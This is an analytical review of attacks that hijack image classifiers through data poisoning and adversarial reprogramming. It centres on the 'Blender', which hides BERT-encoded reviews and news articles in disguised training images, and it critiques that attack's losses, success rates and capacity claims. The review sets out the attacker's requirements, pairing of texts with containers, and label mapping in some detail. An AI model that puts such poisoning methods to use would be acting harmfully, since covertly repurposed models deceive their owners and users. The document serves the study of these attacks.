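An attacker who saw only the top answer could distinguish at most three topics this way, and would classify at most 21% of the articles correctly if all 14 topics were equally common. Probabilities contain far more information. One topic might correspond to 70% "goldfish" and 20% "ostrich", and another to 40% "goldfish" and 50% "ostrich". Training can spread the topics across the possible combinations, and *M* records which combination belongs to which topic.

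| Task | Old classes available | ViT-Base | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG (4 topics) | 3 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 3 | 96.3 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 93.0 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 10 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 97.2 |

With ten classes, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet did slightly better on DBPedia than they had with the fixed mapping and ten old classes for each category. The transformer's 98.0% almost matches the result of the best text classifier trained from scratch. Neekhara and colleagues think the learned mapping makes the problem easier to optimize.

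The attacker needs the probabilities for every text, both during and after training, so an owner could block this version of the attack by returning only the name of the top class. The experiment also does not show that an attacker could reprogram a classifier trained on only three or ten classes, which might have learned much less that the attacker could use. The victims were full ImageNet networks, trained to distinguish 1,000 classes, with most of their outputs hidden from the attacker.

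### When reprogramming works

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried to explain what makes a network easy to reprogram. They had found that ImageNet classifiers could be reprogrammed to classify ordinary handwritten digits, but a small network that already classified Chinese digits could not, even though its original task seems much closer to the new one.

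Their explanation concerns the original form of reprogramming, in which the attacker adds the same program δ to every input. For each input *i*, the gradient *g*ᵢ lists how quickly the loss changes as each pixel changes. Let *g* be the average of these gradients over all inputs. If the loss behaves roughly like a straight line, then

loss with program ≈ loss without program + δ · *g*.

Each pixel of the program can take values from −1 to 1. The best choice is to push every pixel as far as it will go against the sign of the average gradient, which lowers the loss by ‖*g*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *g*. A large average gradient therefore means that one program can achieve a lot. Two things make it large: a large number of pixels, and inputs that "agree" about which way each pixel should move. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement by

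*r* = ‖*g*‖₁ / (average of the ‖*g*ᵢ‖₁),

which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two inputs have two pixels each. If their gradients are (3, −1) and (3, 1), both inputs benefit from a darker first pixel but need opposite changes to the second. The average gradient is (3, 0), so *r* is 3/4. If the gradients are (3, −1) and (−3, 1), they cancel and *r* is 0, because any change to the program that helps one input hurts the other equally. Zheng and colleagues add that *r* reaches 1 whenever the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), but this is wrong, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal and give only 1/2. The measure reaches 1 when no two gradients have opposite signs at the same pixel.

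They tested the account on 14 combinations of network, original task and new task, all with images. Networks trained on ImageNet classified Chinese digits with 97% to 98% accuracy and ordinary digits with about 90%. Networks trained on Chinese digits reached only 19% to 22% on ordinary ones. Similarity between the tasks made no difference, but a larger border helped somewhat. EfficientNet's accuracy on ordinary digits, for example, rose from 71% with the smallest border to 91% with the largest.

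The evidence on agreement is weaker than it first appears. *r* correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.98) when measured after the attacker had fitted the program, but showed no significant correlation when measured beforehand. The two networks with the highest initial agreement, above 0.9, were the ones trained on Chinese digits, which failed. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the correlation after fitting is unsurprising and that nobody can use it to predict success. The objection seems right, because an attacker who has already fitted the program can measure its accuracy directly. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), which presents a different kind of attack, still cites the number of input dimensions and agreement between gradients as the conditions for success.

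The straight-line approximation itself is also open to doubt. Zheng and colleagues expect it to hold for small changes or for networks whose response is close to linear, but a reprogramming border can use the whole range of pixel values. Elsayed and colleagues had already pointed out that reprogramming cannot work on a fully linear classifier. In such a classifier, a border only adds a constant to each class's score, so it can make "goldfish" more likely for every input but cannot change how the classifier treats the digit in the middle.

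A border can do more in a nonlinear network. Englert and Lazić proved that an attacker can reprogram a two-layer network with random weights to tell two noisy patterns apart with accuracy as close to 100% as desired, if the input is large enough and the network is no wider than its input. The program leaves alone the neurons whose responses happen to help with the new task and pushes those that hurt toward zero, where they stop contributing. They also proved that training the network on certain very simple datasets can reduce the attacker's accuracy to close to guessing. That fits the failure with Chinese digits, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to networks that learned only a simple function from a small, simple dataset.

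In experiments with six standard architectures, Englert and Lazić also reprogrammed untrained networks to read digits, with accuracy not far below what Elsayed and colleagues had reported for trained ones. They did this by properly setting the layers that rescale the signals inside the network. Five of the six untrained networks in the original experiments had scored below 50%, perhaps only because of bad scaling.

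None of this theory covers text directly, because text inputs do not all share one program. Two reviews with no words in common share only padding. The closest equivalent would be consistency for each word. The square for "terrible" has to work in every review that contains the word and at every position in the image, so it can only be useful if training on those reviews mostly pushes its pixels in the same direction. This seems likely for a strong keyword and less likely for a word like "not", whose effect depends on what follows. If so, reprogramming should do best on tasks that a few keywords can settle, which roughly describes the topic and review tasks.

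Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best on large networks trained on large, varied datasets and given a simple new task. The text experiments of Neekhara and colleagues fit that description closely. A CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual target of the poisoning attacks, fits it less well, so an attacker who could not influence its training might get much poorer results.

### Later work

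Most recent research on reprogramming treats it as an efficient way to adapt a model rather than an attack. The 2025 survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* groups it with prompt tuning, which trains artificial tokens to steer a language model toward a task. Research on reprogramming image models has mostly kept to image tasks. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) adapts CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to new image tasks. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) covers models whose weights the user cannot see. It tests its method on image classification because the main earlier methods for such models did the same.

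Defenders in computer security have made some use of cross-modal reprogramming. Chen, Li and Wu, in *Adversarially Reprogramming Pretrained Neural Networks for Data-limited and Cost-efficient Malware Detection*, made an ImageNet classifier detect malicious software, and Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards cost-efficient vulnerability detection with cross-modal adversarial reprogramming*, used the approach to find software vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues designed their method to work with or without access to the classifier's weights, so full access may be a requirement of how Neekhara and colleagues trained their squares rather than of cross-modal reprogramming in general.

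## The Blender: putting sentences into training images

Neekhara and colleagues' reprogramming attack represents a word by the same colored square in every text. Zhang and colleagues instead use a language model, which takes the surrounding words into account, and hide its output in an ordinary-looking picture. Their network, the Blender, adapts the Camouflager by adding parts that prepare the text.

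### From a sentence to an image-sized array

The second sentence of the dental review, "No one can beat it!!!", would be praise on its own. The language model, BERT, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding for each one. The embedding of "beat" depends on the rest of the review, so it can differ from the word's embedding in a review that praises a restaurant.

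The attacker first fine-tunes BERT, or trains it further, on labeled texts from the hijacking task, presumably to predict a review's star rating. The attacker then discards the last layer, which makes the prediction, and keeps the embeddings of all the tokens. Before the attacker uses any images, these embeddings already reflect what BERT has learned about ratings.

It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on only the 5,000 texts they used for poisoning. They say they fine-tuned it on the "hijacking dataset", but they also use that name for the full collection from which they drew the 5,000.

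BERT's output is a table with a row of numbers for each token. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, each row has 768 numbers, so a review of 100 tokens becomes a table of 76,800 numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the adapter has to shrink the table. Its first layer averages groups of neighboring numbers (average pooling), and four convolutional layers then turn the result into an array the size of the victim model's input.

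An attacker could submit this array directly as an image. Zhang and colleagues also tried that, but the result looks like random noise, which an owner would easily spot. The rest of the Blender hides the array in a container image.

### Two encoders or one

Let *t* be the text, *B* BERT, *A* the adapter, *x* the container image and *z* the fused image. In the version with two encoders,

*z* = *D*( *E*₁( *A*( *B*(*t*) ) ) ‖ *E*₂(*x*) ).

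The first encoder, *E*₁, compresses the adapted text, and the second, *E*₂, compresses the container. Each has four convolutional layers. The Blender joins the two codes end to end and passes them to the decoder, *D*. The formula is the same as the Camouflager's, except that *A*(*B*(*t*)) replaces the hijacking image.

The decoder has four transposed convolutional layers, which work roughly like convolutional layers in reverse, spreading each number over a patch of a larger array. The last layer applies the tanh function, which keeps every value between −1 and 1 so the attacker can convert it to a valid brightness.

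In the version with one encoder, the joining happens earlier:

*z* = *D*( *E*( *A*( *B*(*t*) ) ‖ *x* ) ).

Here the Blender joins the adapted text to the container image itself, most naturally by stacking the two along the channel dimension, which requires them to have the same height and width. If each has three channels, the encoder receives six. The encoder can combine text and image from its first layer onward, whereas a design with two encoders first combines them in the decoder.

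Using a single encoder probably saves little computation, although Zhang and colleagues present the saving as large. The attacker needs BERT in either version, and the smaller BERT has about 110 million weights. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of filters in their encoders, but an encoder with the Camouflager's filters has fewer than 100,000 weights.

### What the losses compare

As in the Camouflager, a visual loss keeps the fused image close to its container and a semantic loss is supposed to put the hijacking content into it. The visual loss is

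visual loss = ‖ *z* − *x* ‖²,

which adds up the squared differences between the two pictures, where the Camouflager uses the L1 distance. Squaring makes one large change more costly than many small ones. For example, changing a single pixel value by 10 costs 10 under L1 but 100 under the squared loss, while changing ten values by 1 each costs 10 under both. Training the Blender therefore favors traces that are faint and spread over the whole picture. This may be part of the reason why Zhang and colleagues find its hidden content harder to see than the digits in the Camouflager's pictures.

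The semantic loss compares the text with the fused image:

semantic loss = ‖ *L*( *A*( *B*(*t*) ) ) − *F*(*z*) ‖².

*F* is the image classifier VGG11, and its output is the embedding of the fused image. *L* is a linear layer, which computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias.

The Camouflager needs no such layer because one feature extractor processes both the hijacking image and the fused image, so the two embeddings have the same length and each position represents the same feature in both. A sentence can't go through VGG11. If the adapted text is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it has 3,072 numbers, but the standard VGG11 outputs 1,000, one for each ImageNet class. The attacker can't subtract one from the other until *L* has converted the text to 1,000 numbers, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for including *L*.

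Even if the lengths matched, the seventh number from the adapter would have no inherent connection with the seventh output of VGG11, because a one-star review has no natural set of VGG11 features. Training has to create a correspondence between the adapter's numbers and VGG11's outputs, and *L* allows it to.

The attacker trains the Blender by minimizing the unweighted sum of the two losses. Zhang and colleagues call both losses mean squared errors, but their formulas are sums of squares that aren't divided by the number of entries. With 3,072 pixel values and 1,000 features, using sums instead of means gives the visual loss about three times as much relative weight.

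The two designs compare as follows:

| Part | Camouflager | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking input | Image | Text |
| Preparation of the input | None beyond resizing | Fine-tuned BERT, then the adapter |
| Encoders | Two, with four convolutional layers each | Two or one, with four convolutional layers each |
| Joining | After encoding | After encoding (two encoders) or before it (one) |
| Decoder | Four transposed convolutional layers | Four transposed convolutional layers |
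| Distance | L1 | Squared error |
| Image feature extractor | MobileNetV2, second-to-last layer | VGG11, output |
| Target of the semantic loss | Hijacking image's embedding from the same extractor | Adapted text after a trained linear layer |

### Could the Blender satisfy the loss without the text?

The different targets in the last row raise a question about the published loss. The Camouflager's target for a given hijacking image never changes, because the attacker does not train MobileNetV2, but the Blender's target can change during training. Zhang and colleagues write that training updates the parameters of the Blender and the linear layer, and they define the Blender as including BERT and the adapter. Taken literally, this makes the whole text side (BERT, the adapter and the linear layer) trainable and leaves only VGG11 fixed.

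If so, training could lower the semantic loss by making the target easier to match, without putting any text into the picture. Suppose a trained Blender does put text into its images, and the total loss for three reviews, averaged over all the containers, is 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, for an overall average of 0.30. Now suppose the text side changes so that it gives the second review's output for every review. The Blender will then make every fused image as if it contained the second review, and the average loss will fall to 0.25. But the images will no longer contain anything about the review the attacker wants to classify.

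The same step works for any number of reviews, because the lowest of several averages can't be higher than the overall average. If reviews are paired with containers at random and the text side can learn to ignore its input, some constant target does at least as well as one that carries text.

Researchers who train networks to produce matching embeddings call this problem collapse. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. When both sides of the comparison could adjust freely, the network quickly minimized the loss by giving every image the same output. A classifier trained on those outputs was 0.1% accurate, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They prevented the collapse with a stop-gradient, which treats one side of the comparison as a fixed target during each update,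 and accuracy rose to 67.7%.

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) studies a setup closer to the Blender's. They trained embeddings of pictures and embeddings of class labels to match, using a squared error. Giving every picture and every label the same vector reduces this loss to zero. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose quickly and then fell as the label embeddings moved together. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a different loss and warns that a small training loss is therefore no evidence that an embedding holds the information it should.

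Unlike these networks, the Blender keeps VGG11 fixed and requires the fused image to resemble its container. A constant target is still possible, because the argument about the three reviews holds under both constraints. Freezing BERT would not prevent this, because the linear layer can produce a constant by itself if its weights shrink to zero and only the biases remain. A stop-gradient on the whole text side of the semantic loss would prevent it. But the linear layer appears nowhere else, so it would then never change, and Zhang and colleagues list its parameters among those they train. They do not say whether the code behind the experiments freezes any of these parts or uses a stop-gradient.

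The Blender can't have collapsed completely in the experiments, since the victim models sorted the texts far better than chance. The attack success rate also changed little between Blenders trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and for 500, and didn't show the late decline that Yao and colleagues saw. This may be because training starts from a fine-tuned BERT, whose embeddings already differ between one-star and five-star reviews, and never makes the target constant. Small differences between the fused images may be enough for the victim model, if they are consistent.

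It is unclear how much the semantic loss contributes. An attacker could find out by training a Blender on the visual loss alone and checking whether the hijacking still works, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

### Pairing, labels and queries

For each victim model, Zhang and colleagues took 100 container images from the original dataset and removed them from the owner's training data. They also drew 5,000 texts from the hijacking dataset, 1,000 for each class, and assigned each to a random container. Each container therefore carries an average of 50 texts.

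Because of the random assignment, the victim model can infer a fused image's label only from the traces of the text, not from the container. If all the one-star reviews were hidden in pictures of horses, the model could learn to classify horses as airplanes and ignore the text. It would then misclassify genuine horses and fail on a one-star review hidden in a picture of a dog.

Salem and colleagues redrew the pairs in every epoch, but Zhang and colleagues describe only a single draw. If the pairs stayed fixed, the semantic loss would have another loophole, because the text side could memorize which container belongs to each review and use that container's VGG11 features as the target. A Blender that copied every container perfectly would then have a total loss of zero without carrying any text. But the published samples show the same review in three different containers, so at some stage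 Zhang and colleagues paired at least one review with more than one picture.

After training the Blender, the attacker uses it to fuse the same 5,000 texts with containers and labels each picture according to its text's class. The Sogou News topics map one-to-one to image classes in order, as the Yelp ratings do, so sports, the first topic, becomes "airplane" on a CIFAR-10 model, and automobiles, the fourth, becomes the digit 3 on an MNIST model. If the containers are spread evenly over ten classes, about nine in ten of these labels will not match what the picture shows.

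An owner who checked the training data by hand might notice so many wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using containers that are hard to label. The attacker trains an image classifier on the candidate pictures, ranks its mistakes by confidence, and picks containers by hand from the most confident ones. Their main experiments use random containers.

After the owner trains the victim model, the attacker fuses each new text with a container image and queries the model with the result, as in the horse example. Each text has to go through BERT, the adapter, the encoder or encoders, and the decoder. The attacker needs VGG11 and the linear layer only to train the Blender and can delete them afterward.

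### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the usual access for hijacking by data poisoning, which means adding labeled pictures before training and querying the model afterwards. They also need labeled texts for the hijacking task and enough computing power to fine-tune BERT and train the Blender. For the label mapping, they must know the names of some of the victim model's classes, one for each class of the hijacking task. They would also have to know or guess the size of the pictures the victim model accepts, since the adapter produces an array of that size.

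As with the Camouflager, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's architecture (ResNet-18 in the main experiments, not VGG11) or its hyperparameters, the settings its owner chose for training. The attacker doesn't need the owner's pictures either, since any set of images can serve as containers. The task was easier in the main experiments, though, because the containers came from the same dataset as the victim model's training pictures and so resembled them closely.

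Zhang and colleagues mention that users who contribute training examples, companies that supply computing resources, and intruders might be able to poison the data. An intruder or a computing company could often do more than add pictures. Someone who runs the computers on which the owner trains the model might be able to copy the model or change its weights directly, and would have less need to hide an attack in the training data.

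The attack makes most sense for an ordinary contributor, who might struggle to supply enough pictures. The 5,000 fused images make up 8% of the combined training data for MNIST and 9% for CIFAR-10. For STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 labeled training pictures, they make up half. Zhang and colleagues point out that owners of large models often have millions of training examples, among which 5,000 would hardly be noticeable. However, their experiments don't test whether so small a share would teach the model the hijacking task.

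## The Blender's success rates on four image benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the Blender on six pairings of a text task (Yelp star ratings or Sogou News topics) with a main image benchmark (MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or STL-10 photographs). Guessing would score 20% on either text task. In each pairing, the victim model was a ResNet-18 network, and the attacker hid 5,000 texts in 100 container images. A fourth benchmark, Tiny ImageNet, had a different victim model and much weaker results on the original task.

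The table shows the results for the Blender with two encoders. The version with one encoder scored about the same. The "text classifier" column gives the ceiling for the attack success rate (ASR).

| Hijacking task | Original task | ASR | Text classifier | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | MNIST | 65% | 69% | 99% |
| Yelp | CIFAR-10 | 68% | 69% | 93% |
| Yelp | STL-10 | 65% | 69% | 93% |
| Sogou | MNIST | 94% | 95–96% | 99% |
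| Sogou | CIFAR-10 | 94% | 95–96% | 93% |
| Sogou | STL-10 | 95% | 95–96% | 92% |

Zhang and colleagues state the 68% figure directly. They report the other two Yelp results as four points below the text classifier, which puts them at 65%. The abstract lists the three Sogou results in the opposite order from the body, with 95% for MNIST and 94% for STL-10. One of the lists must be wrong, but the difference is one point.

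They call the loss of utility negligible, but they report the clean models' accuracy only as bars in a chart, so the exact loss is unknown. An accuracy of 93% on STL-10 is high for a network trained on only 5,000 labeled photographs, so the victim models may well have started from pretrained weights.

The differences between the image benchmarks are probably noise. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't say how many texts they tested. If they used 1,000 reviews, sampling alone could move a score of 68% by three points in either direction.

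### Why Yelp scores lower than Sogou

Switching the text task from Yelp to Sogou raises the ASR by 26 to 30 points on each image benchmark, while switching the benchmark for a given text task changes it by at most three points. An STL-10 photograph has about 35 times as many pixel values in which to hide content as an MNIST digit (27,648 versus 784), yet the ASR for Yelp is 65% on both.

The ordinary text classifier, which uses no images, shows almost the same gap between the two tasks, and so do much older methods. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), which introduced both text datasets, tests a range of classifiers on them. The table compares the results of three of those classifiers with the Blender's results on CIFAR-10.

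| Method | Yelp | Sogou |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 59.9% | 93.5% |
| Weighted counts of phrases up to five words | 54.8% | 97.2% |
| LSTM (a neural network that processes words in order) | 58.2% | 95.2% |
| Blender and hijacked CIFAR-10 model | 68% | 94% |

Topics are easy to classify because sports articles and finance articles use different words. Star ratings are harder because two customers may describe the same meal in the same way, yet one gives it four stars and the other gives it five. The reviews themselves are not hard to understand. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), the language model BERT correctly classifies 97.7% of Yelp reviews as positive or negative, but correctly predicts the exact number of stars for 69.9%.

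This also means 68% may understate how useful the hijacked model would be, because an attacker who only wants to separate praise from complaints isn't affected when the model confuses four stars with five. Zhang and colleagues don't report which ratings the victim models confused.

The Yelp result looks more impressive than the Sogou result once both are compared with older methods. The best method in the 2015 comparison, trained on all 650,000 reviews, got 62.1% of the Yelp ratings right, and the hijacked image classifiers beat it by three to six points. On Sogou, they score only slightly higher than weighted word counts and two or three points lower than counts of short phrases. Only the Yelp result needed a modern language model somewhere in the attack, and the Blender contains one, BERT.

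Oddly, the ceiling for Sogou is also below the score for phrase counts. The dataset may be a poor match for BERT. Its makers converted the Chinese articles to Pinyin, which spells Chinese in the Latin alphabet, and marked the tones with digits, so the word for sports appears as "ti3 yu4". A language model trained on ordinary English or Chinese text would have seen little writing like this. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, and news articles are often longer. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* uses another version of the Sogou data, with Chinese characters and six topics, and finds that 46% of the articles exceed the limit. BERT still classifies 97.6% of the articles in that version correctly.

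### Five thousand texts against the whole dataset

Zhang and colleagues stress that the attack performs nearly as well as the ordinary classifier with 5,000 texts, whereas the ordinary classifier was trained on the complete training set. They give the size of that set for Sogou as 90,000 articles, but that is the number per topic, and the whole set has 450,000.

The limit of 5,000 texts is less of a handicap than it looks, because BERT has already learned a great deal about language from unlabeled text and needs few labeled examples for a new task. On movie reviews with two classes, *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* reports 82.7% accuracy after fine-tuning on 100 reviews, or 0.4% of the training data. Fine-tuning on all 25,000 reviews raises accuracy to 94.6%. With 5,000 texts, a fine-tuned BERT might therefore get fairly close to its best score on either task. If Zhang and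 colleagues fine-tuned the Blender's BERT on the full text dataset, which their description allows, the attack had no handicap in learning the language task. The limit would only affect how many examples the image classifier had for learning to recognize the traces.

### How much of the training data was poisoned

The 5,000 fused images make up 8% to 50% of the training data, depending on the benchmark. Their share is higher within the affected classes, because the label mapping puts 1,000 fused images in each of five image classes and none in the other five.

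| Original dataset | Genuine training pictures | Poisoned share overall | Poisoned share in each reused class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 7.7% | about 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9.1% | 17% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 50% | 67% |

In the STL-10 training set, two out of three pictures labeled "airplane" are fused images, most of which show something other than an airplane. The hijacked model still classified 92% or 93% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

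That seems to depend on the container photographs. Zhang and colleagues also poisoned the models with the adapter's raw output, which is undisguised noise-like pictures. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this attack did almost as well as the full one. On STL-10, utility fell to 46% with Yelp and 33% with Sogou. Hiding the text in photographs therefore disguised the poison and also protected the original task, at least when half the training data was poison. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps a network can use much the same features for real and fused photographs, while training on noise pushes it toward different ones.

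They also varied the number of fused images, using Yelp and CIFAR-10. With 2,500 images, the ASR was below 60%. With 5,000, it reached the level in the main results, and using 7,500 or 10,000 did not improve it further. The two-encoder version was more sensitive to the amount of poison than the one-encoder version.

The paper's percentages for this test, from 4.2% to 16%, are slightly too low. They were calculated by dividing the number of fused images by 60,000, the paper's figure for clean images, but 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images are reserved for testing. With 50,000 clean training images, fused images make up 4.8%, 9.1%, 13.0% and 16.7% of the training set in the four cases.

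The plateau after 5,000 is expected, because at 68% the attack was already within a point of the ordinary text classifier and more poison could add almost nothing. A harder text task, or one with more classes, might need more than 5,000. There are no results below 2,500, so nobody knows where the attack stops working altogether.

The number of fused images may matter more than their share of the training data. With 5,000 fused images, the ASR for Yelp was 65% on both MNIST, where they made up 8% of the data, and STL-10, where they made up half. This is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the 5,000 fused images and add increasing numbers of genuine pictures of the same kind.

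### Tiny ImageNet

For the fourth benchmark, Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used MobileNetV2 as the victim model. The clean version classified only 27% of the images correctly, so this test provides much weaker evidence about utility than the other three. They attribute the low score to the limited number of samples and the large number of classes, which they give as 1,000.

That is the class count of the full ImageNet. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes Tiny ImageNet as a subset with 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) reports that it has 500 training pictures per class and that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 61.7% on it, so a score as low as 27% is not inevitable on this dataset. STL-10 also has 500 labeled training pictures per class, and the victim models scored above 90% on it, though they had only ten classes to choose from.

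A score of 27% is more typical of a network trained without much tuning. In *DenseNet Models for Tiny ImageNet Classification* (2019), an unmodified ResNet-34 got 99.8% of its training pictures right but only 33.5% of new ones, and a ResNet-50 got 26.2% of new ones. The clean MobileNetV2 may also have memorized its training data.

Even with a better model, average accuracy would be a poor measure of harm here, because the attack reuses only five of the 200 classes. If a model with 27% accuracy were hijacked and got every genuine picture in those five classes wrong, but classified the rest as before, its average accuracy would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the owner used the standard training set, the five classes would have twice as many fused images as genuine ones. The owner would have to check the accuracy of each class to notice the damage.

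Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Tiny ImageNet test that their attack generalizes to "higher-quality images", but Tiny ImageNet's images have less than half as many pixels as STL-10's 96-by-96 photographs. The test does extend the attack to a victim with many more classes, where four-star reviews, for example, are paired with the class "rocker". They give the ASRs for this test only in a chart.

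### Other victim models and feature extractors

To see whether the attack works on networks other than ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues tried it on AlexNet, an older and simpler convolutional network. In a separate test, they changed both feature extractors used to train the Blender, replacing BERT with the language model BART and VGG11 with MobileNetV2. The table gives the ASR for Yelp, again with two encoders.

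| Setup | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 65% | 68% | 65% |
| AlexNet as the victim model | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| BART and MobileNetV2 in the Blender's training | 68% | 69% | 63% |

All nine figures lie between 63% and 69%. The ranking of the benchmarks changes from row to row, which is another reason to treat the small differences in the main results as noise. AlexNet's utility fell by up to three points, and Zhang and colleagues call the drop with the new extractors negligible. Since they changed both extractors at once, a gain from one could have hidden a loss from the other.

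BERT adds a special token to each text, and this token's embedding is meant to summarize the whole text. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Blender only this embedding instead of those of all the tokens, the ASR for Yelp on CIFAR-10 fell from 68% to 22% with two encoders but rose slightly with one. Both versions received the same embedding, so it must have contained enough information about the rating. The version with two encoders evidently failed to put that information into the images.

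A score of 22% is almost exactly what guessing would give. The Blender would also score about this if it had collapsed and produced fused images with no information about the review, which its published loss would allow. Zhang and colleagues call the single encoder's result surprising but don't investigate the cause. A few repeat runs would show whether the two-encoder design always fails on this input or whether one training run went wrong.

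### The spare-capacity hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues suggest that hijacking works because image classifiers have more capacity than their original task needs, and the hijacking task can use the rest. To test this, they sought a victim model with no spare capacity and chose a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Unlike a convolutional network, its structure doesn't favor patterns among neighboring pixels.

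An MLP with an accuracy of only 53% performed well on the hijacking task and kept its accuracy on the original one. The researchers took the low accuracy as a sign that the MLP had no redundant capacity, in which case the hypothesis predicts that the attack should fail. They conclude that low-capacity models are vulnerable too, which increases the risk.

Low accuracy on test pictures doesn't show that a network has low capacity. Test accuracy measures how well the network generalizes to examples it hasn't seen, and a network with the capacity to fit a lot of data can still generalize badly.

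*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) contains a nearly ideal counterexample, an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 units that gets 100% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures right but only 52% to 53% of the test pictures. When the researchers replaced all the training labels with random ones, the network still learned every one, which it could only have done by memorizing 50,000 arbitrary pairings of picture and label. The MLP also has more weights (1.7 million) than the small version of AlexNet in the same experiments (1.4 million), which scores 76% to 81% on the test pictures. The finding still stands ten years later, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes it as the starting point for the puzzle of why neural networks generalize at all.

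Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of their MLP, but its 53% matches. It most likely had ample capacity for 5,000 fused images whose labels follow a consistent pattern. So the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the spare-capacity hypothesis, and it doesn't show that low-capacity models are vulnerable. One could test this by shrinking a single architecture until it can barely fit its own training images, and hijacking each version along the way. If the hypothesis is right, either the ASR or the utility should start to fall as the spare capacity runs out.

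A weaker version of the idea may need hardly any spare capacity. When Ghorbel and Bouzidi passed handwritten digits through a ResNet-18 with random weights and plotted its internal features, the digits formed distinct clusters. If an untrained network already separates inputs this well, a hijacked network might only have to connect existing clusters to the right outputs. But the plot covers only plain digits, and fused images might not separate as easily.

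The MLP generalizes poorly from one photograph of a horse to another, but it generalized well from the fused reviews in its training data to new ones. Recognizing the Blender's traces must therefore be easier than recognizing objects, at least for this network.

### Reusing a Blender

Training a Blender takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use one for several attacks. They first used the Blender trained on Yelp reviews and CIFAR-10 containers to hide reviews in MNIST and STL-10 pictures. Utility stayed the same and the ASR fell only slightly. The three image datasets have pictures of different sizes, so they must have resized something, but they don't describe how.

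They then swapped the text tasks, with CIFAR-10 models as the victims. When a Blender trained on Yelp reviews hid Sogou articles, the ASR was 93%, one percentage point lower than with a Blender trained on Sogou. When a Blender trained on Sogou articles hid Yelp reviews, the ASR was 66%, two points lower than with one trained on Yelp. Utility was 94% in both cases.

These results are almost too good to be true. If they are right, an image classifier could predict the exact star ratings of English reviews from the embeddings of a BERT fine-tuned to sort romanized Chinese news by topic, nearly as well as a text classifier trained on 650,000 of those reviews. But the ASR for Yelp dropped significantly when Zhang and colleagues used a BERT without fine-tuning, and it is hard to see why fine-tuning on Chinese news would prevent that drop.

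More likely, they fine-tuned BERT again for each new task and reused only the parts that make the picture, though their description leaves this unclear. If so, the attacker wouldn't have to retrain the adapter, encoders or decoder, but would still need labeled texts and a newly tuned language model for every task.

The last reuse test used a third text task, CoLA, in which the model judges whether an English sentence is acceptable. "They can sing" is acceptable, and "Usually, any lion is majestic" is not. Zhang and colleagues trained a Blender on Yelp and Sogou together and used it to hide CoLA sentences. The ASR was 80%, compared with 76% for a Blender trained on Yelp alone and 77% for one trained on Sogou alone. Utility was 93%.

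CoLA's two classes are uneven. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that 70.5% of its sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answers "acceptable" scores 70.5%, well above the 50% expected from coin flips. A classifier could reach 80% by accepting every acceptable sentence and rejecting only a third of the unacceptable ones. The joint Blender's 80% is 9.5 points higher than the score from always answering "acceptable", and the two Blenders trained on single tasks are about six points higher.

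The 2018 paper warns that accuracy favors classifiers biased toward the larger class, so it also reports a correlation coefficient, which averages zero when answers are unrelated to the true labels, however uneven the classes are. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy. They balanced the two classes when they drew the Yelp and Sogou texts for poisoning, but they don't say whether they did the same here or kept the natural mix of sentences. If the test set was balanced, the baseline would be 50%, and 80% would be a much stronger result.

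Even people score well below 100% on CoLA. Five linguistics doctoral students, all native English speakers, agreed with its labels on 86.1% of sentences on average. The best neural network in the 2018 paper scored 77.2% on sentences from the same publications as its training data and 73.2% on sentences from others. If the test used CoLA's natural mix of labels, a hijacked image classifier at 80% did better than that network, although it had the advantage of a newer language model in the Blender.

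The gain of three or four points is weak evidence that two training tasks are better than one, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way. The labels of CoLA's official test set are private, so they probably tested on the 1,043 sentences of its development set, where three or four points amount to 30 or 40 sentences. One run of each Blender isn't enough to tell whether a difference that small would appear again in repeated runs.

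### No published replication

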